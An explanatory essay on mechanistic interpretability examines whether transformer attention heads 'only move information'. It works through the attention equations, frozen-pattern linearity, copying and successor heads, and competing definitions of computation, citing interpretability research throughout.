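# Does attention only move information? What the transformer's equations settle and what has to be tested

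## The claim and the parts of an attention head

A transformer is a type of neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Almost every current language model is one, including the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer holds a set of numbers for each place in the text and alternates two kinds of layer that change them. Attention layers make the numbers at one place depend on those at other places. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the numbers at each place separately. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals, often summarise the difference by saying that attention moves information and the MLPs compute.

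Part of that summary follows from the definition of attention and holds for every transformer. Another part depends on what "moving" and "computing" mean, and a third is a claim about trained models that could turn out false. Telling them apart requires knowing how an attention head works, including its formula.

### The residual stream and the layers that write to it

A model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's place in the sequence is its position. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. From then on, it has one vector per position that it keeps updating, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the Anthropic paper from which much of this vocabulary comes, gives the vector's length as hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in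 large ones.

Layers never replace the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds a new vector to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, slightly simplified, one block of a transformer amounts to two additions:

$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Here $h$ stands for the residual streams at all positions together. The residual stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have written so far. A later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. After the last block, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model makes its prediction from these scores.

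The MLP layer has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix $W_1$ maps the vector at one position to a longer one. The activation function $\sigma$ then acts on each entry separately; the original transformer used ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. $W_2$ brings the result back to the length of the residual stream. The same calculation runs at every position, with no input from any other. A transformer with only MLP layers would therefore have to predict each next token from the current token alone. Information moves between positions only through attention.

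### What one head does

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Take one of them, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. Three learned matrices turn $x_i$ into three shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

An attention head uses a query, a key and a value. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives the usual description, in which the query represents the information a position seeks, the key represents what a position offers, and the value holds the content. "Seeks" and "offers" are metaphors. The head compares queries with keys, and the result determines how much of each value goes to each position.

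The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides this by the square root of the vectors' length, which gives a score for each pair of positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

The divisor is there for the sake of training. As Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains, dot products of longer vectors tend to be larger, and large scores early in training would put nearly all the weight on a single position and leave badly scaled gradients. The scores then go through the softmax:

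$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

The softmax exponentiates every score, which makes it positive, and divides by the total, so the weights for position $i$ sum to one. The sum stops at $i$ because models that predict the next token mask out all later positions. Without the mask, a position could read the token it has to predict. The weights form the attention pattern $A$, a matrix whose row $i$ lists how much position $i$ reads from each position.

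In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the phrase "A scared, winged creature" and imagine a head that gathers adjectives for the noun. Suppose the scores at "creature" are 2 for "scared" and for "winged", and 0 for "A", the comma and "creature" itself. Since exp(2) is about 7.4 and exp(0) is 1, the total is about 17.8. Each adjective gets a weight of about 0.42 and each of the other tokens about 0.06. The head's output at "creature" then consists mostly of the adjectives' values, which makes a verb like "fly" easier to predict than one like "stroll". If the score for "winged" rose to 3, its weight would rise to about 0.66 and that of "scared" would fall to about 0.24, although nothing about "scared" had changed.

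The last step is to average the values with these weights and map the result back to the length of the residual stream with an output matrix, $W_O$. Written out for position $i$, the head's output is

$$o_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad \text{where } W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Queries and keys can be eliminated in the same way. Substituting their definitions into the score gives $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, divided by the same square root, so the score depends on the two residual streams through a single matrix, $W_Q^\top W_K$. This leaves the head with two parts. The QK circuit scores pairs of positions and so determines the pattern $A$. The OV circuit, which is the matrix $W_{OV}$, determines what the head writes when it attends to a position. *Progress on Attention*, an Anthropic research update by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, associates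 QK with the question "where is information moving to/from?" and OV with "what information is being moved?"

The head computes the attention pattern $A$ afresh for every text, from the same $x$ that it multiplies by $W_{OV}$, although the formula makes $A$ look like a fixed matrix of weights. The text therefore affects the output in two ways, through the content that the head passes along and through the pattern. Most of the dispute over whether attention "only moves" information concerns the second.

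Textbooks usually say that the model stacks the averaged values from a layer's heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as cutting the matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products. The heads therefore work independently, and their outputs add up in the residual stream. The formulas above also leave out biases and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Elhage and colleagues omit these too, arguing that one can fold biases into the weights and, up to a varying scale factor, do the same with normalisation.

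### The claim in 2021 and now

Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer work independently, then wrote that "the fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." A head reads from one token's residual stream and writes to another's. Which token it reads from is separable from what it reads and how it writes it. The companion exercises on Transformer Circuits, the site where their paper appeared, describe information moving from a subspace of one token's residual stream to a different subspace of another's, so the information may well be encoded differently when it arrives.

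"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" describes moving information as the fundamental action of attention heads, not their only action, and the rest of the paper suggests that "only" would be too strong. The paper studies small transformers without MLP layers, leaving only attention between the embedding and the output. It compares the one-layer models to look-up tables. It describes the two-layer models as much more like "a computer program running an algorithm", and attributes the difference to heads building on the output of other heads. When one head changes where a later head attends, the paper describes the effect as "not reducible" to movement of information. The claim about the fundamental action applies to a single head whose attention pattern is already known.

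More recent writing often separates attention from MLPs more sharply. Beckmann and Queloz, two philosophers of AI, describe attention heads as routers that carry relevant information across residual streams, while MLP layers "perform computations" within a single stream. Zhao, in a monograph on the theory of deep learning, writes that "attention moves information between positions, and MLPs transform each token representation", and captions a diagram of the block as communication through attention combined with token-wise computation through an MLP. None of them writes that "attention only moves information", but they imply it by assigning computation to the MLP. They also qualify this division elsewhere. Beckmann and Queloz concede in a footnote that a head's value and output matrices can combine and recall information too, but defend the division because MLPs are larger and hold over two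 thirds of the parameters. Zhao refers to the results of several heads as "partial computations".

Barez and colleagues write that attention modules "primarily route, aggregate, and compose information". "Primarily" leaves room for exceptions, and "compose" is hard to classify as either moving or processing information. Anthropic's wording has shifted towards saying that attention does both. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that attention layers "conditionally move and process information" between positions. Chris Olah co-authored both this paper and the 2021 paper. On this wording, MLPs and attention both process information, MLPs within a position and attention between positions.

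### The argument in five steps

The strong version is seldom argued for at length. Its best case is probably an argument along these lines:

1. Attention heads read from residual streams and write to residual streams, and the heads of a layer do so independently, with outputs that add up.
2. With the attention pattern fixed, a head is linear: its output is a weighted sum of the vectors it reads, each multiplied by the same matrix.
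3. Linear mixing across positions is movement of information, not computation.
4. The attention pattern only selects where to read.
5. So attention only moves information.

In step 2, "linear" has its mathematical meaning. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Elhage and colleagues provide the material for the first two steps. They also separate where a head reads from what it passes on, which makes the fourth step tempting. The third step and the conclusion go further than they did.

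The steps are of different kinds, so an objection that refutes one may be irrelevant to another. For example, the equations imply that a head with a fixed pattern is linear, so no experiment on a trained model can show otherwise. But algebra alone cannot show what the heads of a particular trained model are doing.

### Could different weights make it false?

We can separate most of these cases by asking whether any setting of a transformer's weights would make a given statement about attention false. The weights are the numbers in the matrices, which training adjusts. The architecture is everything the designers fix in advance, such as the formulas above, the number of layers and heads, and the mask.

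A statement is an architectural consequence if no setting of the weights could make it false. For example, each row of the attention pattern sums to one because the softmax divides by the total, whatever the scores are. Kamath and colleagues observe another such consequence: any influence between features at different positions must go through attention. A feature here is a direction in the model's activations that represents some interpretable property of the text. Architectural consequences hold for transformers of a given form. Many models, for instance, use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key matrices according to position, so a statement about scores has to account for them.

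If some setting would make the statement false, it may still be true of the models that people train, and then it is a finding. For example, the QK and OV circuits are separate matrices in every transformer, but Jermyn and colleagues found evidence in an 18-layer model that where information moves and what information moves are coupled, in that features that learned both together gave cleaner results. Training had apparently tied together two things that the architecture leaves separate. Their evidence was preliminary, and they asked readers to treat it like results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

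The division of labour between attention and MLPs can itself be a finding of this sort. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces how a language model puts a word back together from its tokens. One experiment used 6,254 pairs of words that share a first token and differ in the second, and patched activations by copying them from the run on one word into the run on the other. Copying the output of an early attention layer closed 1 per cent of the gap between successful and failed reconstruction, while copying the output of the MLP in the same layer closed 53 per cent. The paper concludes that attention transmits information across positions and that the MLP composes it with what is already there. However, the 1 per cent partly reflects the choice of word pairs. Because the words in a pair share their first token, the attention layer had almost the same content to bring over in both runs,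 and its outputs were nearly identical (an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 would mean the same direction). In the companion experiment, patching attention drove most of the effect. The result therefore supports the division of labour for this model, this layer and this task, but other weights could have produced a different one.

An existence result is a proof that some setting of the weights makes a transformer compute a given function. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, proved one that bears directly on the claim: for certain activation functions, a masked attention head can implement an MLP neuron. One working setting is enough to refute the claim that no head can do something, but it does not show whether training arrives at that setting, or at anything like it. Zhao makes the same point about the theorems showing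 that transformers can approximate very broad classes of functions, calling each "a possibility result, not a training guarantee".

The question about weights does not apply to some statements. Two people can agree on every number in a head and still disagree about whether taking a weighted average counts as computing. Neither different weights nor an experiment would settle this, because they disagree about how to use a word. Some definitions are still better than others. A definition of "computing" can be useless if it covers everything, or misleading if it leaves out what most people would recognise as computation. But the case for a definition depends on what it helps to explain, and a proof or a measurement alone is not enough to make that case.

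Some of the five steps are meant to follow from the architecture: heads read from and write to residual streams, their outputs add independently within a layer, and a head with a fixed attention pattern is linear. The step from linear mixing to movement is a choice of wording, since it names an operation whose mathematics has already been given.

The claim that "the pattern only selects where to read" is partly about architecture, partly about wording and partly about how trained models behave. In the architecture, the pattern enters the output only as weights on positions. Whether working out those weights counts as mere selection depends on how we use the word. How much of a model's problem-solving goes into them has to be tested on trained models. Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where they think all the interesting logic lies in choosing which answer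 to attend to.

The conclusion is mixed in the same way. If it is about every transformer, one setting of the weights with which a head does more than move information would refute it, provided there is agreement on what "more" means. A conclusion about only the models people train and use could survive such a counterexample, because its truth depends on what the heads in those models do.

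## What follows once the attention pattern is fixed

The second of the five steps is that a head with a fixed attention pattern is linear. The proof is short and holds for every transformer built on the formulas above. But it applies only while the pattern is fixed, and a linear map can do much more than move a vector unchanged from one position to another.

### From three operations to one

Put the residual streams into a table $x$ with one row per position. Once it has the pattern $A$, a head multiplies by $W_V$, averages across positions and multiplies by $W_O$. Multiplying by $W_V$ or $W_O$ changes each row separately, in the same way everywhere. Averaging combines rows and treats every column alike. Elhage and colleagues write such operations with the tensor product sign, ⊗. To its left stands what happens across positions, and to its right what happens to each vector. With Id for the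 identity matrix, which changes nothing, the head becomes

$$h(x) = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)\,(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})\,(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)\,x$$

Tensor products multiply side by side: $(P \otimes Q)(R \otimes S) = PR \otimes QS$. The left-hand factors multiply to $A$ and the right-hand factors to $W_O W_V$, which is $W_{OV}$. So

$$h(x) = (A \otimes W_{OV})\,x$$

Written out for one position, this is the sum $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} x_j$ from before. The short form makes it plain that the order is irrelevant: a head could average the residual streams first and multiply by $W_{OV}$ afterwards, with the same result. It also makes the linearity plain, since a constant $A$ leaves nothing but multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. (Biases, where a model has them, add a constant.)

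In a running model, $A$ also depends on $x$, so the full formula is $h(x) = (A(x) \otimes W_{OV})\,x$, and the derivation does not show that $h$ is linear in $x$.

### Running the model twice

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating $A$ as a constant. They imagine running the model once and recording every head's attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns in place of the ones it would compute. Algebraically, the second text can differ from the first, provided it has the same number of tokens. The heads then read from the same positions as in the first run, and only the content at those positions changes.

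In a transformer without MLP layers, the second run is a linear function of the tokens from beginning to end. For a model with one layer, the scores for the next token (its logits) are

$$\mathrm{logits} = \Big(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\Big)\,t$$

Here $t$ encodes the tokens, $W_E$ looks up their vectors, and $W_U$ converts the final residual stream into logits. The term with Id predicts the next token from the current token alone, and every other term is one head's contribution. More layers produce more terms but no new kind of function, because composing two heads with fixed attention patterns gives a single map of the same form.

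If the model has MLP layers, the second run is not linear, because their activation functions still operate. This does not show that the MLPs are the model's only source of nonlinearity, since the experimenter removed attention's own nonlinearity by fixing the pattern. The same applies to the attribution graphs on the Transformer Circuits Thread, which freeze the attention patterns to make the interactions between features linear.

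### An example with numbers

A small example has two tokens and residual streams two numbers long, (1, 0) at the first position and (0, 2) at the second. Suppose a head at the second position gives weight 0.75 to the first token and 0.25 to the second, and its OV matrix swaps the two coordinates. The weighted average is 0.75 × (1, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 2) = (0.75, 0.5), and the swap turns it into (0.5, 0.75).

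If both residual streams double and the pattern stays frozen, the output doubles to (1, 1.5), as linearity requires. If the head recomputes its pattern, the weights also change. The original weights of 0.75 and 0.25 have a ratio of 3 to 1, so the two scores differed by ln 3, or about 1.10. Each score is a query times a key, and both have doubled, so the scores quadruple. Their difference is now about 4.39, and the ratio of the weights is 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1.

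| Inputs | Pattern | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 2) | computed | 0.75 and 0.25 | (0.5, 0.75) |
| (2, 0) and (0, 4) | frozen | 0.75 and 0.25 | (1, 1.5) |
| (2, 0) and (0, 4) | recomputed | 0.988 and 0.012 | (0.05, 1.98) |

Doubling every input reduces the first coordinate of the output to a tenth of its previous value, whereas a linear function would double it.

*Temporal Operator Attention* (2026), a paper on time-series models, uses the same scaling in the other direction. As the inputs shrink towards zero, the scores shrink faster, and the softmax approaches equal weights for every position. The paper's proposition concerns mixtures that no attention pattern can express, such as the difference between two positions, which needs a negative weight. But its proof also shows that, in the simple setting it considers, a head that computes its own pattern can match a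 fixed mixture on all inputs only if that mixture is the plain average.

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add a position signal to the vectors just before computing queries and keys, and the size of this signal does not depend on the content. Some heads use it to attend mostly to the previous token, whatever the text. Treating the attention pattern as fixed is nearly accurate for these heads, but for heads whose pattern depends on content, it is accurate only for the recorded pattern.

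### What holds with or without freezing

Linearity depends on the freeze. Two other consequences of the formula do not, and both hold for any weights.

One consequence is that a head's output must lie in the convex hull of the value vectors, because the attention weights are positive and sum to one. With two value vectors, the hull is the segment between them; with three, it is a triangle. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) point out how restrictive this is in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage*. In the example, $W_{OV}$ turns the two residual streams into (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the output (0.5, 0.75) lies on the segment between them. After the residual streams are doubled, the segment runs from (0, 2) to (4, 0), and the recomputed output lies almost at one end. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proves more generally that as the softmax sharpens, the output approaches a corner of the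 hull and the remaining distance shrinks exponentially. At a corner, the head reads from only one position, which is the case that "moving information" describes best.

The hull rules out some simple functions. Richter and Wattenhofer prove that no such average can represent exclusive OR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. This is easy to see if each value depends only on the bit at its position. Two 0s then have the same value vector, so any weighting returns that vector, and the same goes for two 1s. Exclusive OR is 0 for both pairs, so the vectors for 0 and 1 must give the same answer. Any average of them then gives that answer too, so the head cannot tell mixed bits from equal ones.

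Because a head's output must lie in the hull of the value vectors, it is hard for the head to output zero. Opposite values can cancel, so *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) slightly overstates this in arguing that the attention weights cannot bring the output to zero unless the relevant values are themselves zero. But a head must still put its weight somewhere, even when no token is useful. Elhage and colleagues observed heads that attend to certain tokens by default, and the value vectors at those tokens are small, which appears to be how trained models keep the output near zero.

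The hull limits a layer much less than it limits a head. It encloses the vectors after multiplication by $W_{OV}$, which can stretch, rotate or reverse them, so the output need not resemble anything in the original residual streams. Several heads together can also compute what one head cannot. For example, if one head reads the current token and another reads the previous token with the opposite sign, their outputs add up to a difference. Jermyn and colleagues found many features of this kind when they decomposed an attention layer. They were unsure what the features were for, but suggested that these might detect changes from one token to the next, as an edge detector does in an image.

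The other consequence, mentioned earlier, is that in every transformer of this form, information travels between positions only through attention. This is easily confused with its converse, the slogan "Attention only moves information", but it doesn't support the slogan's claim that attention does nothing else.

At the first token of a text, the mask leaves a head only its own position to read from, so the weight is 1 and the output is $W_{OV} x_1$. Every head still writes an output there, even though no information moves between positions. At later positions, a head can do the same by attending to the current position. Jermyn and colleagues decomposed the output of an attention layer and found some features that read only from the current token. They took this to mean that heads do some purely local computation.

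### The caveat about normalisation

Real models normalise the residual stream before it enters an attention head, so the head's output is not linear in the residual stream even when the pattern is frozen. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. Everything except the division is a fixed linear map plus a constant. The divisor depends on the vector, and this is the varying scale factor that Elhage and colleagues set aside.

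If the model normalises a head's input, doubling every residual stream leaves the head's output unchanged, because the divisors double as well. The example above therefore applies to the vectors that reach the head after normalisation. The head is linear in the residual stream itself only if the divisors are fixed along with the pattern.

Each position has only one divisor, so one can also apply it to the attention weights, dividing $A_{ij}$ by the divisor for position $j$. These adjusted weights no longer sum to one, so the convex-hull result, which holds for values computed from the normalised vectors, can fail for values computed from the raw ones.

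### A linear map can copy or transform

Linearity does not determine whether the OV matrix passes on what it reads largely unchanged or turns it into something else, as the coordinate swap does. In either case, a head discards most of what is at a position, because a value vector has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream.

Elhage and colleagues looked for copying in a one-layer model without MLPs. For each head, they examined the full path from token to logits, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Inspecting the largest ones suggested that most heads use much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token makes that same token more likely to come next.

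They summarised such a matrix by its eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix scales it. A positive eigenvalue means, very roughly, that some set of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and the coordinate swap has one of each, 1 and −1. By this test, 10 of the model's 12 heads were copying to a significant degree.

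Elhage and colleagues did not regard the test as proof. A matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own score. A small case is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

A matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 2 can still have −1 in its top-left corner, which means that the first token lowers its own score. Positive eigenvalues therefore show copying only on average. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that other measures, such as how often a token raises its own score more than any other, also indicated copying, but says it is unclear whether any of them captures what "copying" should mean. Some heads in slightly larger models copy in some sense without copying a token. They pick up a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms.

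Later work found more of this selectivity. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) builds on a distinction between heads that copy the exact tokens of an earlier word and heads that copy its meaning. The paper sums the OV matrices of the meaning-copying heads and uses the result as a filter for the meaning in a residual stream. A second filter, made from the token-copying heads, picks out the written form. These matrices work as filters because the heads copy only part of the information they read.

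Some heads in large models do have an OV circuit that mostly copies. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps with rhyme. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after "dream" and promotes another line break. They found that its OV circuit works as it would in a head that repeats text literally, and that only its QK circuit is unusual. Even this head changes the information it moves, turning a feature for "the current token is a line break" into one for "say a line break".

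#### Heads that write the successor

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that do more than copy. When such a head attends to "Monday", it promotes "Tuesday". The same head promotes "February" for "January" and "2" for "1".

Gould and colleagues tested for these heads without using attention patterns. They ran a token's vector through the model's first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits. The head passed for that token if the next item in the sequence scored higher than any other item. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half of a set of numbers, days, months, letters and similar items. They found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

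A linear map can add one to a number. Gould and colleagues found ten directions in Pythia-1.4B that explain much of how this works. Each direction represents a final digit, and the direction for 2 is present in the vectors for "32", "February" and "second". Multiplying the direction for one digit by the OV matrix promotes numbers that end in the next digit. The matrix can store this rule as a table with ten entries because a linear map can send ten independent directions anywhere.

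To test this, they edited the vectors. When they replaced the direction for 5 in "fifth" with the direction for 7, the head promoted "eighth". When the new digit was higher than the old one, such edits worked in 89 per cent of cases for the numbers from 20 to 29 and in 53 per cent for months. They worked much less well when it was lower, because the head favours larger numbers in general, which the ten directions do not explain. The edits also failed for days and letters. The table is therefore only part of the mechanism.

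The first MLP layer also contributes, by producing the vectors that contain these directions. The head's matrix then turns each one into its successor. On ordinary text, the head also helps to complete acronyms, and cases of succession made up only about 38 per cent of the reduction in prediction error that Gould and colleagues traced to the head.

Some successor heads may not move anything between positions. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) looked for successor heads in three models that can continue such sequences. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the leading candidates gave at least 78 per cent of their attention to the position they were writing to. Such a head would read "Monday" and write "Tuesday" at the same position. But the paper chose its candidates by how strongly they attend to their own position, so the high figure is expected and does not show that these heads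 do the incrementing. In Pythia 1B, the top candidate gave 91 per cent of its attention to the previous token instead.

#### Heads that write a related thing

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the idea to 20 relations, including country to capital, verb to past tense and English to French. They used only the weights, without running the model. For each head, they multiplied out the path from token to logits and counted how often the right partner ranked near the top, such as Paris for France. They counted a head as implementing a relation if this happened for at least 15 per cent of the pairs.

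That is an easy standard to meet, but what the heads do on real prompts supports the method. In Llama-3.1 8B, a head's score for mapping countries to capitals correlated at 0.85 with how often it promoted the capital when the model read a sentence about the country. Removing heads gave stronger evidence. Pythia 12B named the capital correctly 97 per cent of the time. Switching off up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads reduced this to zero but hardly changed accuracy on other tasks. Switching off random heads instead left accuracy on capitals at 95 per cent. When the highest-scoring heads for giving the following year were switched off, accuracy on that task fell from 92 per cent to zero.

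The method can find only relations between single tokens, and it reveals little about early layers, whose outputs may not correspond to words. Some heads also behave differently depending on the context. For the relation between a word and its last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 once the head could attend to the rest of the sentence.

An attention head can write information that isn't in the text. Given a prompt about France, a head can promote "Paris" even if the prompt doesn't mention it, because the association is in the head's OV matrix. With its attention pattern fixed, this head is as linear as one that copies, so if "moving" information includes every linear operation, it also includes recalling a capital city.

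### Where a head reads and what it writes

In the formula, any QK circuit can go with any OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors in one-layer models, and they saw many such errors in the weights. Suppose a head helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". At both "in" and "at", it attends back to "keep". What it writes depends only on "keep", so it has to promote both "mind" and "bay" in both places. This also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely.

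Training could still pair the circuits up. The evidence that it does, which Jermyn and colleagues published in 2025, comes from what they call a multitoken transcoder. This is a second network that learns to imitate an attention layer using a large number of simple features. Each feature $f$ has three parts:

- an encoder, which computes an activation $a_f(x_j)$ from the residual stream at each source position $j$;
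- a list of weights $w_{f,h}$, one for each head $h$, which combine the recorded patterns of the original heads into a pattern for this feature;
- a decoder, which is the direction $d_f$ that the feature writes at the destination.

The network's output at position $i$ is then

$$\sum_f d_f \sum_j \Big(\sum_h w_{f,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j)$$

The method takes the patterns $A^h$ unchanged from the original model, so it cannot explain why a head attends where it does, but it can jointly learn which information moves and which heads move it. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on their 18-layer model, with a penalty that kept most features inactive at any one time. Many of the features were easy to interpret, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

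If where a head attends is coupled to what it moves, features learned using the attention patterns should be better than features learned without them. In one of two comparisons, Jermyn and colleagues took features from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reconstruct the residual stream without using attention patterns, and passed each one through the head that carried it most strongly. The features from the transcoder, which is trained with the attention patterns, looked somewhat cleaner, and the researchers counted this as weak evidence of coupling.

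In the other, they trained an encoder purely as an autoencoder and added a decoder that moved each of its features through a single head. These features were much harder to interpret than those of an ordinary transcoder also limited to one head per feature. They also reproduced the layer about as well as the transcoder's did or substantially worse, except when very few features were active and the errors were large. Jermyn and colleagues concluded that trained models probably couple the two.

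The gap could also arise because a head reads only a small part of the residual stream. Features tuned to that part would have an advantage over features tuned to the whole stream, even if where the head attends had nothing to do with the content. The comparisons do not distinguish this explanation from coupling.

The same experiments bear on whether a head is the right unit to study. When each feature had to use a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Jermyn and colleagues took this as moderate evidence that models spread some attention behaviours over several heads. They also found signs of spreading across layers. One autoencoder trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as separate autoencoders for each layer.

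Evidence from other methods is mixed. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced attention layers with thousands of small units that learn their own patterns, and found that about a quarter of the units corresponded to several original heads. Within groups of units that share a QK circuit, the units often did related things, as coupling would predict, but in some groups He and colleagues saw no clear connection.

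*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple parts. In the attention layers, these parts typically spanned several heads. Two of the QK interactions examined were involved in detecting "it" followed by a verb such as "is", and they had similar OV circuits. But the model's previous-token behaviour used non-overlapping parts of the OV circuit, so the same rule about where to read can be used for different content.

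Luger and colleagues, including Jermyn, were more cautious in May 2026 about behaviours spread across attention heads. They still suspected that such behaviours exist but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. They also noted a weakness shared by multitoken transcoders and He and colleagues' method. Each feature or unit can write in only one direction, so a behaviour such as succession, which needs many directions, is split across several features or units.

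If where a head attends and what it writes are linked in trained models, results from a frozen pattern need careful interpretation. Imposing one text's pattern on another can make a head read tokens it would never have attended to. The output is still a linear function of the head's input, but training never shaped what the head writes in that situation. The same caution applies to relations read off an OV matrix. An entry that maps France to Paris matters only if the QK circuit makes the head attend to France.

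## What counts as moving and what as computing

The third step of the argument that "attention only moves information" is that all linear mixing across positions counts as movement, even when a head reads "France" and writes "Paris". The fourth is that the attention pattern only selects where to read. Both steps rely on a distinction between computing and moving or selecting, so whether they hold depends on what "computing" means.

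Researchers use these words too loosely for their usage to settle what counts as moving and what as computing. In *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) split a head's query-key products into routing, which redistributes information between positions, and filtering, which scales how relevant positions are to each other. They call both parts "computations". *HyperMLP* (2026) uses "routing" for what a ReLU does, because the signs of the entries determine which of them get through. Beckmann and Queloz describe attention heads as routers, but they also compare an MLP layer to a "sophisticated switchboard" that connects features, and a switchboard also routes.

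### Four possible criteria

At least four definitions of computing seem to be in play. In each, a "source" is the residual stream at one position.

- Nonlinearity: an operation computes if it is anything other than a fixed linear map of its inputs plus a constant.
- No single source: an operation computes if its output sometimes contains more than any one source could supply. More exactly, there is no fixed function $g$ such that, on every text, the output equals $g(x_j)$ for some position $j$. The position may change from text to text, but $g$ may not.
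- Combination: an operation computes if some number in its output depends on two or more variables, where a variable is a token or the strength of one feature at one position. An operation that relays variables one by one does not compute.
- No fixed rule: an operation computes if replacing it with a weighted sum, with weights chosen before the text arrives, would make the model's predictions worse on the texts it has to handle.

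The best reason to adopt the nonlinearity criterion is that linear maps compose into linear maps, so a network made only of them could do no more than a single matrix, however many layers it had. The fixed-rule criterion is similar, but it concerns behaviour on real texts instead of the formula. If a ReLU neuron's input were positive on every text, its formula would still be nonlinear, but a fixed rule could replace the neuron without loss.

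Five simple operations show how the criteria differ. Three are attention heads: one always attends to the previous token and copies each feature it reads, one attends equally to every position up to its own, and one puts nearly all its weight on the position that best matches its query and copies from there. The other two are the embedding lookup, which turns a token into its vector, and a ReLU neuron that reads several features at its own position. "Yes" means the operation computes.

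| Operation | Nonlinearity | No single source | Combination | No fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | No | No | No | No |
| Head that averages uniformly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Head that picks a source by content | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Embedding lookup | No | No | No | No |
| ReLU neuron | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The head that picks by content has the same answer as the ReLU neuron in every column. Both select, since a ReLU outputs the larger of its input and zero. In a footnote, Beckmann and Queloz similarly compare the selectivity that attention gets from its dot product and softmax with that of an MLP's activation function. So anyone who argues that attention doesn't compute because it only selects has to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to MLPs. None of the four criteria puts the boundary between moving and computing where the slogan has it, between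 attention and MLPs.

The uniform head counts as computing under half of the criteria and as moving under the other half. Suppose its value is 1 for an opening bracket, −1 for a closing bracket and 0 for anything else. Its output is then zero exactly when the text so far has as many closing brackets as opening ones. No single token contains that information, and most people would call working it out a computation. But the head is linear and always applies the same rule, a plain average.

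The single-source criterion has an odd consequence. Each MLP neuron reads only one position, so no MLP neuron ever computes by this standard, while an averaging head does. This is the slogan in reverse. The criterion also excludes AND, the logical operation that gives 1 only if both its inputs are 1, because the output of AND always equals one of its inputs. A definition of computing that leaves out AND is hard to defend. One could repair it by requiring the same position to supply the output on every text, but it would then be close to the combination criterion. (A head that spreads its weight over several positions, as many do, passes the single-source test as well.)

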